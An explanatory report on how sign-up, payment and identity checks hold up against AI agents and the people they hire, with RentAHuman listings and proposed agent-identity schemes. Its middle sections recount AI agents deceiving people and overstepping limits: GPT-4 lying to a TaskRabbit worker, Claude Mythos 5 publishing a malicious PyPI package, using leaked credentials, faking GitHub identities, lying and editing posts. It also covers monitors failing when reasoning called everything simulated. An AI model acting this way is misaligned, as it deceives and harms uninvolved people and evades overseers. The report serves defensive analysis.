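North Korean remote workers have used American helpers to get past employers' checks. In July 2025, a US court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to 102 months in prison for hosting company laptops at home, which made workers abroad appear to be in the United States. According to the Justice Department, the scheme used 68 stolen identities, deceived 309 American businesses and brought in more than $17 million. In November 2025, the department announced guilty pleas from three men who had let such workers use their identities. Two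 of them had also taken employers' drug tests in the workers' place, so even a physical check did not establish who would do the job.

### What happened in the TaskRabbit test

The best-known case of an AI model getting a person's help comes from a 2023 test of GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. In the short version told in the press, recounted by Cox in Vice, a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, asked the model whether it was a robot. The model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved its CAPTCHA. The Alignment Research Center's own log, *The TaskRabbit example*, is longer and less dramatic.

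The evaluators chose the plan and told the model that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a person to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name, a phone number, an email address and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no browser, so a researcher typed and clicked as it instructed, described each page in text and was "fairly forgiving" when a command was ambiguous.

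The model wrote the job description, offered $20 and picked a worker. The worker didn't ask who wanted the account or why, and opened it within minutes of getting the details, which completed the assigned task.

The famous exchange came afterwards, when logging in to the new account required another CAPTCHA. The model planned to delegate it to another copy of itself, which couldn't have solved it either. A researcher replaced this plan with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs, and the model asked the worker for help. The worker solved one, the site produced another, and the worker asked, with a laughing reaction, whether the customer was a robot. The model reasoned that it should hide that it was one and make up an excuse. It got the CAPTCHA answer, but left a five-star review and a tip before going back to the login page. By then the CAPTCHA had expired, so the model never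 logged in.

*Modern-day Ghost Stories*, a newsletter essay that draws on an analysis by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, argues that people have made too much of the test. That is fair regarding the model's independence, since humans supplied the plan, the money and one crucial idea, and carried out the actions. But the model came up with the lie itself. The researcher had suggested asking the worker for help, not deceiving them, although a prompt containing a "fake name" had already pointed towards deception. The Center helped the model deliberately, to explore what slightly better models might do. In its later evaluation, people intervened only when a model refused a task.

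The test shows that a worker may suspect they are helping a robot, ask about it and help anyway. It also shows that a casual helper compares badly with a specialist, since the worker took five or six minutes over each CAPTCHA and the job cost $28.64 before the tip. The test can't show whether an agent could get an account and money by itself, because the evaluators provided both.

### Marketplaces built for agents

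Since early 2026, AI agents have been able to hire people through sites built for them. The largest, RentAHuman, opened on 1 February. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) describes how it works. A developer connects an agent to the site, and the agent can search for people by location and hourly rate. It can message one of them directly or post a "bounty", a public listing that workers apply for. The site holds the payment in escrow until the agent approves the worker's proof that the job is done, usually a photo with a time or location stamp. RentAHuman also accepts tasks from people, so a listing there doesn't necessarily come from an agent.

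The site has far more workers than jobs. By March 2026, about 590,000 people had registered and a co-founder counted more than 5,500 completed jobs, fewer than one for every hundred workers. The site now advertises more than 787,000 profiles. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that a WIRED reporter who offered to work for $5 an hour earned nothing in two days. One agent offered the reporter $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic for an AI startup, then sent ten messages in 24 hours when the reporter hesitated. Becher relays the reporter's impression that human founders were micromanaging some of the supposedly autonomous agents to promote their companies.

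Becher gives a figure of 11,300 active bounties, but this may count worker places rather than separate listings. When Mehta and Deshkumar collected all 303 public listings on 20 February, the home page showed 12,049 "total bounties", exactly the number of worker places in those listings. A single listing can offer 500 places for following a social media account. If the site counts completed jobs in the same way, a few such listings could account for many of the 5,500 completed jobs.

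Requesters had marked 37 of the 303 listings as completed, but 35 of those had no place filled. The sample gives little independent support for the company's figure, but it doesn't prove that almost nobody worked, because it leaves out deleted listings and direct bookings.

The profile *RentAHuman*, on the website of the company's investor Y Combinator, mentions data collection for robotics firms and a laundromat managed by AI. These ordinary jobs may suit the site better than its publicity stunts. Its competitors have barely started. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, searched three such sites on 31 May and found 980 listings on RentAHuman, one on the second site and none on the third.

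### Requests to get past a check

Mehta and Deshkumar had two people independently classify the February listings. Most were harmless, but some were requests for the help that account controls are meant to make unnecessary or impossible.

| Request | Pay per worker | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Open new email accounts | $12–15 | 87 and 8, for two listings |
| Open a verified account on a financial platform | $150 | 35 |
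| Help with a one-time code | $60 | 79 |
| Stand in for someone in job interviews and daily meetings | $60 an hour | 72, for a related listing |

The prices are high compared with those in the older markets. A bulk buyer can get an American phone verification for about 26 cents, so paying $12 or more for an email account makes sense only for someone who can't use the cheaper option or doesn't know about it. Applying for a job also doesn't mean a worker completed it, and some workers may have applied to every job on the site without reading the listings.

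Other listings offered $3–5 in cryptocurrency for registering with an exchange and completing its identity check. The exchange would have correctly identified each applicant, but not whoever was paying them to apply.

It is much less clear how many of the hirers were agents. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the 303 listings arrived through channels meant for software. One account posted 20 listings under three names, a median of 28 seconds apart. This strongly suggests automation, but a person with a script could do the same. The listings for email accounts and the job-interview stand-in came through the ordinary web page. In May, 72 of the 779 genuine tasks in YeckehZaare's sample were labelled as coming from an agent or bot. Nobody had verified the labels, and half of the 72 tasks came from a single display name.

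### What the hirer has to reveal

Workers on RentAHuman often have to identify themselves. YeckehZaare found that 31% of the tasks called for some proof of the worker's identity, and 24% required the worker to sign in to, verify or post from an outside account. Customers reveal less about themselves. RentAHuman's home page advises them to check a worker's verification but mentions no similar check on customers. In February, the site's data described the customer as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 from the software channels, so workers could not reliably tell whom or what they were working for.

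How the hirer pays probably matters more than the name on the listing. According to API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*, an agent signs in with a key, which works like a password for software, and can fund the escrow by card or in a stablecoin, a digital token that tracks the dollar. A card normally leads back to someone a bank has identified, while a stablecoin payment leads to a wallet that may have no name attached.

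Some hiring sites are stricter. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* ties each requester to an Amazon or Amazon Web Services account and lets the company ask for more information to verify the requester's identity. On OpenTrain, an agent's hiring request waits for approval before anyone is hired or any money moves, and the customer needs a payment method on file or enough credit. The approval step would probably stop an agent that exceeded its instructions, unless the person approving its requests had stopped reading them.

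### Resold access to AI models

AI companies' own account checks can fail in the same way. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) covers a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on 24 November. The agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, as attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models. A reseller can pass the sign-up checks once and then sell access to many buyers, including attackers the AI company has never checked.

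Reselling account access makes attribution harder, because investigators who trace a harmful session to an account find only the reseller and must rely on whatever records the reseller kept. Heavy, varied use may make such an account easier to spot, and closing it cuts off all its buyers at once. But those buyers can look for another reseller or run an open model on their own hardware, which requires no account with an AI company.

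### The price of involving a person

Each helper has to be paid and could report the job. At $13 per account, the median pay in Mehta and Deshkumar's account-fraud category, three accounts would cost $39 and 10,000 would cost $130,000. Suppose each helper has a 2% chance of reporting the job. With three helpers, there is a 94% chance that nobody reports it, but with a hundred the chance falls to 13%. Human help is therefore risky for a bulk operation and fairly safe for someone who needs only a few accounts, including someone targeting a single victim.

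Refusals are also weaker protection than they seem, because the hirer needs only one person to agree. If 87 people consider a suspicious request and each has a 95% chance of turning it down, the chance that all of them do is about 1%. Some requests don't look suspicious, because a worker sees only their own instructions. A phone call to confirm a building's opening hours, for example, sounds innocent whatever it is for. A worker who goes to the police may have little to give them beyond a display name and a chat log. The payment record is likely to be more useful, at least if the hirer used a card.

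The hiring site sees more than any one worker and could refuse the listing. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules, such as looking for requests to open accounts or to move the conversation to another app. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, only one of them wrongly. This result probably overstates how well the rules would work, because they were written after the same listings had been classified, and a hirer who knew the rules could reword a request. Still, the rules would have been an easy improvement for a site where Mehta and Deshkumar found no sign of moderation.

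An agent with no money can't use most of this market, because workers expect to see their pay in escrow first. It might still get small favours without paying. One of the two researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, did it and sent a screenshot, but was never accepted or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that this is common because so many "completed" listings had no worker, though requesters may also have closed listings for innocent reasons. A worker might follow a page on the promise of pay, but few people would hand over a verified bank account without seeing the money first.

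An agent is more likely to pay a helper with its user's money than with its own. One account named "Cursor Agent" posted seven listings for software and design work, apparently from inside a code editor, and Mehta and Deshkumar think the developer may not have known. In such a case, investigators can trace the payment to a real customer, who can cancel the card. If an agent paid with stablecoins it had earned and held in its own wallet, there would be no customer to trace, and the helper might be the only person investigators could identify.

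## Incidents in which agents tried to open accounts on the live internet

Benchmarks and price surveys mostly measure one control at a time. In 2026, AI agents encountered several controls in sequence on the live internet, during cybersecurity tests that went further than the testers intended. Each agent's task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The agents registered with outside companies because an account looked useful for the task, although nobody had told them to. The companies didn't know about the tests, so their sign-up checks worked as they would have for any other visitor.

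### Claude Mythos 5 and the Python Package Index

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a run in which its model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a fictional company. The prompt described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The agent decided to publish a malicious package on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry from which most Python software is installed, so that the company might install it.

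The agent needed an account to publish on PyPI, an email address to open the account, and a phone number to get the email address. It found no free number and couldn't get the money to buy one. It then went back to looking for an email provider, found a free one that PyPI accepted, and registered.

In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment with a timeline of the run's 1,881 actions, each a single step such as running a command. The agent had settled on its plan by action 69. It tried many email providers between actions 85 and 300, then looked for a phone number until about action 560, with a brief attempt to get money. It published the package at around action 1,400, so about 70% of the actions came between the plan and publication. The runs in this group of incidents each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. If the actions were about equally long, the agent took somewhere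 between 7 and 24 hours to publish the package after settling on its plan.

The agent kept working on the account after most people would have given up, because it had no other task. Its session eventually timed out, though, so a two-day wait before new accounts could publish would probably have outlasted it.

The agent presumably spent much of its time after action 560 on PyPI's bot defences. InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that these attempts took up hundreds of pages of a 1,022-page transcript. The agent read distorted text easily. It found it much harder to pick the odd animal out in a picture puzzle, and spent a long time comparing two nearly identical crocodiles. Even after it learned to solve the picture puzzles, it kept taking more than two minutes to decide, and by then the check had expired.

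Schneier wrote about this struggle in September. The agent eventually answered the CAPTCHA in time and got its account, so two reports overstate the CAPTCHA's effect. Capelouto (2026), in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, reported that the CAPTCHA had stumped the agent, and InternetUA's opening lines even credit bot protection with stopping the agent.

The time limit probably hindered the agent more than the pictures did. A correct but slow answer passed in Song and colleagues' benchmark but failed on PyPI. A short limit works only while models are slow, and it also shuts out people who need more time.

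Payment controls held better than any others the agent faced. It tried to use credentials for online payment processors and searched for cryptocurrency, but got no money from either. At one point it entered a test card number on a checkout page that it described as simulated in its written reasoning. One of Anthropic's interpretability tools, which turn a model's internal activity into text, sometimes with invented details, described a real page with a button to pay $1. Phone verifications cost so little that the agent may have lacked only a very small sum, which a person with a bank card could have paid, saving the agent hours of work.

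### One lenient provider is enough

At the email stage, the agent could try many providers and needed only one to work, so the formula for CAPTCHA retries applies, with providers in place of tries. The earlier formula for the price of an account doesn't fit this stage because it assumed that an attempt must pass every check in a row. If each provider independently has a 5% chance of giving the agent an address without a phone number, ten providers give it a 40% chance and thirty give it 79%. A website can limit retries, but no email provider can limit how many other providers a visitor tries, and each may see only one failed registration, which looks ordinary. PyPI could have accepted addresses from fewer providers, but that would have turned away developers who use the small ones.

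### Fifteen installations in under an hour

PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package in under an hour, which is quick by the registry's usual standards. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, PyPI closed 66% of its malware reports in 2025 within four hours of receiving them.

It was still too slow to prevent harm, because 15 outside systems had already installed the package. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to examine them, so no ordinary developers seem to have run the code. But one company's scanner leaked its access credentials, and the agent used them to get into the company's live database. The agent was then preparing a second malicious package when the session ended.

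PyPI's screening caught the code but did not establish who had uploaded it. Anthropic learned of the incident only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem. The review found three incidents at three organisations. By the time of the announcement, Anthropic had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

### What the model took to be real

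In July, Anthropic wrote that the model had believed PyPI to be part of the simulation, and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it had changed its mind, and it now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model had written. It attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence piece by piece judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but during the run the model clearly treated evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

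One of those rare moments came at PyPI's sign-up page, where the model noted that the bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". It then reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would not be okay, but decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. When researchers later replayed this part of the run and questioned the model, it said it would abort if it met identity verification that looked genuine. Anthropic reports no such check in the run, so this was not tested. Given how the model handled the rest of the evidence, there is little reason to believe it would have stopped.

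Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When the model was about to commit to its plan, signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which it described the target as real or possibly real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. When a line explicitly identified the host as live on the public internet, the model never tried to publish by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

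In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company. It acted against the company's site in about 69% of unaltered replays. Adding a banner stating that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was reading. More serious actions, such as scanning the site or trying to change data, fell from 21% to 2%. A registration page could easily carry a similar notice. This might stop an agent that has strayed from its instructions, but it would do little to stop one whose principal wants the account and tells it to carry on.

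### False identities on GitHub

The second case comes from the UK's AISI, which ran seven models on two practice networks in late July 2026. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

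In the most serious run, Mythos 5 chose an open-source project on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Willison (2026), who quotes AISI's technical report at length, notes that the agent seems to have mistaken the project for part of its task. The agent opened a GitHub account and proposed a change that contained malicious code. It then opened a second account, posing as another developer, and endorsed the change. It researched the project's two maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and emailed them under invented names.

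An outside user grew suspicious, ran the code in an isolated environment and warned publicly that it was malware. The agent denied this and used its second account to support the denial. A maintainer still rejected the code. AISI says that the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless after someone challenged them, and that it considered continuing under a new identity.

GitHub's sign-up checks therefore let one agent appear as two people who agreed with each other. Two accounts were too few to look like bulk registration, but they were enough to put pressure on one person. The maintainer could reject the bad code without knowing who was behind either account. Someone facing a false accusation or a threat wouldn't have that protection, because there would be no code to inspect. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

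Some agents used existing accounts instead of opening their own. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in public, according to OpenAI (2026). A limit of one account per person would not have caught this sharing, since GitHub would still have seen only one account. Reselling access to AI models exploits the same weakness, although in these incidents nobody paid for the access.

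GPT-5.6 Sol also registered its own accounts with outside providers of domain-name and connection services. It used one of these services to make a server in its test environment reachable from the public internet. The server held material for attacking software on the practice network, but the set-up didn't work, and OpenAI found no evidence that any real system had contacted the server. The agent's instructions listed the networks it could attack and several systems it could not, but didn't cover how it could use its internet connection. Nothing in OpenAI's description of the incident suggests that any provider raised an alarm.

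On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. By then the agent on GitHub had been active for more than a day. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that testing without monitoring was the failure common to the summer's incidents.

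### Which controls held

| Agent and site | Control | Outcome | Time or effort | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, PyPI | Email providers' sign-up checks | Delayed the agent, which then got a free address | About 215 actions at first, and more later | Anthropic, in its July review |
| Mythos 5, PyPI | Phone number and payment | Stopped the agent on this route | About 260 actions | Anthropic, in its July review |
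| Mythos 5, PyPI | CAPTCHA | Delayed the agent, which then passed | Hundreds of pages of transcript | Anthropic, in its July review |
| Mythos 5, PyPI | Malware screening | Removed the package after 15 installations | Under an hour | PyPI's automatic systems |
| Mythos 5, GitHub | Account sign-up | Missed two false identities | Part of a run of about 34 hours | AISI, after an alert about network traffic |
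| Mythos 5, GitHub | Review of the code | Stopped the malicious change | Part of the same run | An outside user and a maintainer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, several providers | Account sign-up | Missed the agent | Part of a single run | AISI, when it reviewed the runs |

The agents got free accounts by persisting, but they got nothing that cost money. Their failure to pay is weaker evidence about the controls than their success at signing up, because Mythos 5 looked for money only briefly, seems to have treated at least one payment page as fake, and had no card within reach. In a simulated office task during training, the same model found a colleague's credit card, considered that using it might be financial misuse, and then used it on the grounds that it was in a sandbox. Anthropic found that the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour this way in about 0.025% of its training episodes, including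 some in which it guessed card numbers or submitted made-up financial details. An agent working for an ordinary user may well have access to a saved card, in which case the payment step would stop very little.

No sign-up check identified who was acting. PyPI had an address at a free email provider, and GitHub had invented names. The link to Anthropic and AISI became public because both organisations read their own logs and came forward. Somebody who had used an agent to attack a victim would not do that, so investigators would have to start from network records and hope that the company hosting the model could find the session.

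### How much the tests can say about ordinary agents

The testers had switched off safeguards that AI companies normally apply to their public models. Anthropic ran the PyPI transcript through the cyberattack filters that it ships with Claude Fable 5, a generally available model. The filters would have stopped the session at the instructions, long before the agent reached a sign-up page. A separate filter that reviews an agent's actions one by one would have blocked 66% of them. A third monitor, designed to catch sabotage, flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. Without access to that reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

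These filters don't cover every agent. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that invited security organisations get Mythos 5 without the filters built into Fable 5. An open model running on someone's own hardware has only the safeguards that person adds.

The tasks also made this behaviour more likely. The agents had instructions to attack something, and AISI says that a mistake in some of its prompts led agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. That mistake doesn't explain every case, because agents sometimes broke out of the intended scope even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. An agent with an ordinary task, such as booking a hotel, has much less reason to invent a second person.

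The sample was also small. Nine of 43 runs is 21%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. Even that range assumes the runs were independent, which they were not, because some agents used accounts that others had left behind. Wider searches suggest that such incidents are rare in testing as a whole. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents of this severity, including the PyPI one. However, most of those transcripts probably came from agents with no route to the internet, so the search is weak evidence of how an agent with an open connection would behave.

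This limits what the cases show about how often agents would try to open accounts under false names. It matters less for judging whether the controls would hold if they did, because PyPI, GitHub and the email providers were real, and an agent deliberately told to register there would have faced the same checks.

### Newer models in the replication

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents to see how other models would act. It counted a run as severely harmful if the agent did any of several things, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person, planting malicious code or breaking into somebody else's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of theirs.

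Newer generations don't always behave better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which are older than Mythos 5, scored 21% and 22%, lower than either of the newer models. Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier, which Anthropic partly explains by its choice of which version to release. It trained two versions, one of which had practised accepting failure when a task was impossible. It released the other, partly because its employees found that version more usable, and now thinks that leaving out this training was a mistake. Websites can't see such decisions, but the decisions may affect how many agents try to register under a false name.

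The absolute rates are unreliable because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised them. In these tests, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and a parallel investigation by AISI (2026) appeared on the same day in October. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether the newer models did better because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested. If they did better because they recognised the test, the 31% and 33% could be too low for a live website, where a model isn't being tested.

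The rates could also be too high if the models would have held back when they thought the people were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they would have. In AISI's simulated replications, Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

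## Identity schemes for AI agents

PyPI and GitHub had no easy way to learn that their visitors were agents in a security test, or whom to contact about them. Several groups have proposed ways for agents to carry that information.

"Agent identity" can refer to four claims. Suppose an agent tries to book a flight. The airline may want to know which software it is dealing with, which company runs that software, which customer the agent is acting for, and what the customer has allowed. An agent could prove the first three and still buy a business-class ticket that the customer hadn't authorized.

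| Claim | Who can vouch for it | Scheme that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Which software this is | The company that built or runs it | Agent IDs |
| Which company runs it | The company itself | Web Bot Auth |
| Which person it acts for | An identity provider, such as a login service | Delegated credentials; personhood credentials show only that there is a person |
| What that person allowed | The person | Delegated credentials |

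Proposed "know-your-agent" checks, named after know-your-customer rules, cover some or all of these claims. A bank that buys one therefore needs to ask which claims it verifies.

### Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth lets a company show that a web request came from its agent. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the current draft. Meunier works for the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, and Major for Google. The process has four steps:

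1. The operator creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public key at a secure web address, usually a standard location on its own domain.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key. The signature covers at least the name of the site, a creation time and an expiry time. The request normally also gives the address of the public key.
3. The site fetches the public key, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature against it.
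4. The site applies its own policy. It may let the agent in, limit how many requests it makes, or turn it away.

Without signatures, a site has to identify a program by the name it gives, which anyone can copy, or by its network address, which may belong to a cloud company with thousands of customers. Signatures make impersonation much harder. If real agents had signed their requests at the marketplace Pogorelec described, and the marketplace had checked the signatures, it could have told the agents apart from the password thieves posing as them.

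A valid signature proves only that the request came from someone who holds a key published at that address. It doesn't show that the operator is honest, that the agent is harmless or that a customer authorised the request. Meunier and Major's draft also leaves authenticating human users out of the protocol and forbids tying a signing key to a specific person. The minimum signature doesn't cover the request's contents, so it is a poor record of what an agent ordered.

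Anyone who controls a secure web address can publish a key without showing identification. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon the address and start again at another. The draft includes no measures to prevent this, because it "targets honest clients that want to be recognised". A site can treat unfamiliar addresses with suspicion, but this will also slow down honest newcomers.

Signatures might have helped in the GitHub incident. AISI knew its agents had internet access, so it could have routed their traffic through a system that signed it. GitHub could then have seen that the traffic from two supposedly independent developers came from the same source. Signatures probably would not have helped PyPI, because Anthropic believed its test had no internet connection, so it had no reason to set up signing.

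### Credentials that record permission

A site that needs to know about the customer as well as the company needs more than a signature. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the login standards that already let, for example, a calendar app read a user's flight bookings. The scheme uses three digital tokens. A user token from a login provider contains information about the person. An agent token describes the software. A delegation token, which the user signs, links the other two and can state what the agent may do and until when.

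The user logs in to the provider, registers the agent there and signs the delegation token. The agent then shows its tokens to a service, which checks them with the provider. The service learns which account the agent acts for, but that account may be only an email address. Since a mailbox costs almost nothing, a delegated credential can be valid without identifying a particular person.

Permissions on resources, such as files or accounts, are easier to enforce than permissions on tasks. South and colleagues suggest that users write an agent's limits in ordinary language, have an AI model translate them into precise rules, and review the result. Users may miss a mistranslation, or approve so many requests that they stop reading them. The service also has to enforce the rules, because the agent may misunderstand or ignore them.

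Such a credential could have stopped an agent from deleting the mail server in *Agents of Chaos*, if the server accepted only requests to read and send mail. It would have done less to stop the agent that harassed customers to keep them from cancelling, because contacting customers was part of that agent's job and a rule that allows messages can't easily exclude harassing ones.

Later work deals with what happens after the user has granted permission. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a November 2026 survey, describes a system called MiniScope in which an intermediary holds reusable passwords and keys. The agent asks the intermediary to act and never holds the passwords or keys itself. This would have kept agents from obtaining the GitHub access token in the AISI tests. Another system, VERA, handles agents that several people share. If one person withdraws permission, the agent keeps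 its access only while someone else's independent permission is still valid.

Two copies of an agent can together exceed a spending limit if both check it before either payment goes through. If an employee may spend $500, for example, two copies of their agent could each spend $400. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes reserving the money against the limit before issuing a single-use credential. Its scheme also checks the agent against the same company record that governs human staff. According to the paper, Visa already has a protocol for authenticating agents to merchants.

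### A serial number for each session

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt et al., 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with one user. The ID would consist of a unique identifier and other information, such as safety documentation, past incidents and links to any agents the instance created, but it would not have to name the user.

They illustrate this with a scammer whose agent creates several sub-agents to make phone calls. The phone company records each sub-agent's ID. When victims complain, investigators follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent, and the company running it can identify the user. An ID attached to the call or message would also connect the split evidence that Chocron and colleagues described, because the AI company would know which session to look for.

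IDs for AI agents help against a phone scammer only if the telephone company demands them. Otherwise, the scammer could use a system that doesn't issue IDs or run a model on their own hardware. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring IDs mainly for high-impact uses, including large payments and contact with people. For other uses, they would admit agents without IDs but limit how much those agents can do. They acknowledge that people could lend IDs, although a borrower might damage the ID's reputation.

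*Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds agent channels, which are separate entrances to a site for agents. A site could shut its channel during an attack without locking out human customers. It could offer faster service or higher limits there to persuade agents to use the channel. The paper suggests that building these channels may be urgent, because agents will have less reason to use them once they can handle ordinary web pages well. Capable agents can now operate a browser, so the opportunity to introduce them may already be passing.

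### One credential per person

The operators of an anonymous forum may not care who an agent's user is, but may still want to stop one user from running 500 agents. Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials for this purpose. To limit each person to one credential, the issuer needs a check with some link to the offline world, such as a face-to-face appointment or a passport, which the applicant originally had to obtain in person.

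The holder then shows a site that they have a valid credential by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. The holder has a different pseudonym at each site. Signing up again at the same site produces the same pseudonym, but neither the issuer nor other sites can link the holder's pseudonyms. A holder could also use the credential to vouch for an agent. If the agent misbehaved, the site could suspend the holder and refuse any other agents they vouched for.

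The limit of one credential per person applies to each issuer separately. Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, so that no single organisation can shut a person out of the internet. If a site accepts three issuers and allows one account per credential, each person can open three accounts. Someone who wants 10,000 accounts would then need credentials from at least 3,334 people, but a harasser who wants three needs only their own.

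A credential holder can verify an account and hand it to an agent, or sell the use of the credential to a stranger, much as a money mule does with a bank account. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if sites allow unlimited accounts per credential. They propose caps, expiry dates and repeated checks that the original holder still has the credential, but none of these can stop a holder who is willing to help.

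They also consider a person who gives an agent a single verified dating profile to deceive others, and argue that the deception is less likely to succeed with one profile than with many. That is true of a swindler who approaches hundreds of strangers, but having only one profile would do little to hinder someone who is targeting a former partner. Banning that person would help more, because they would soon run out of credentials to return with.

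World, formerly Worldcoin, is the largest scheme of this kind. Adler and colleagues report that it announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. World scans applicants' irises to establish that each is a person who has not already registered, and its agent tools let a verified user link an agent to the resulting proof. ERC-8004, a standard for listing agents on the Ethereum blockchain, requires no name, document or proof of personhood. Anyone with a cryptocurrency wallet can register an agent, and other users can leave feedback about it.

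| Scheme | What registration requires | What a site can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | A secure web address | That the same operator has returned |
| Delegated credentials | An account with a login provider | The account, the agent and its permissions |
| Agent IDs | Access to a system that issues them | Which session acted, and whom to ask about it |
| Personhood credentials, including World's | Evidence of being a new person | That a person vouches for the agent |
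| ERC-8004 | A cryptocurrency wallet | The agent's listing and any feedback |

### Standards and use in late 2026

Web Bot Auth is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. It replaced Meunier and Major's earlier draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture*, which has expired. Meunier and Major submitted the new draft as an informational document in June 2026 and had changed its intended status to a formal standard by August. The August version expires in February 2027 unless they renew or replace it. Companies can use the protocol in the meantime, but the details may change.

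In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations could identify and authorise AI agents, and asked for comments on a possible project.

Few agents seem to identify themselves yet. In the Arkose figures that Lagonsin reported, only 2.3% of legitimate agent sessions included a verified statement of identity. A site with similar traffic that required one would turn away nearly all legitimate agents along with the harmful ones.

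### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon has so far had little success in using the law to make AI agents identify themselves. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an AI tool that shops on Amazon for its users, and Amazon objected that the tool did not disclose that it was an agent. The public dispute began in November 2025, according to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026). Amazon sued and won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred the tool from buying on its site, but Perplexity got the injunction overturned.

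On 4 August 2026, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers much of the western United States, lifted Amazon's injunction against Perplexity's AI shopping agent. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the court thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains the court's reasoning that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the court also said the ban would limit consumer choice and hold back a "nascent technology".

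Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Lifting the injunction did not end the case (Begeek, *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web*, August 2026), but Perplexity's tool may keep shopping on Amazon while the lawsuit continues.

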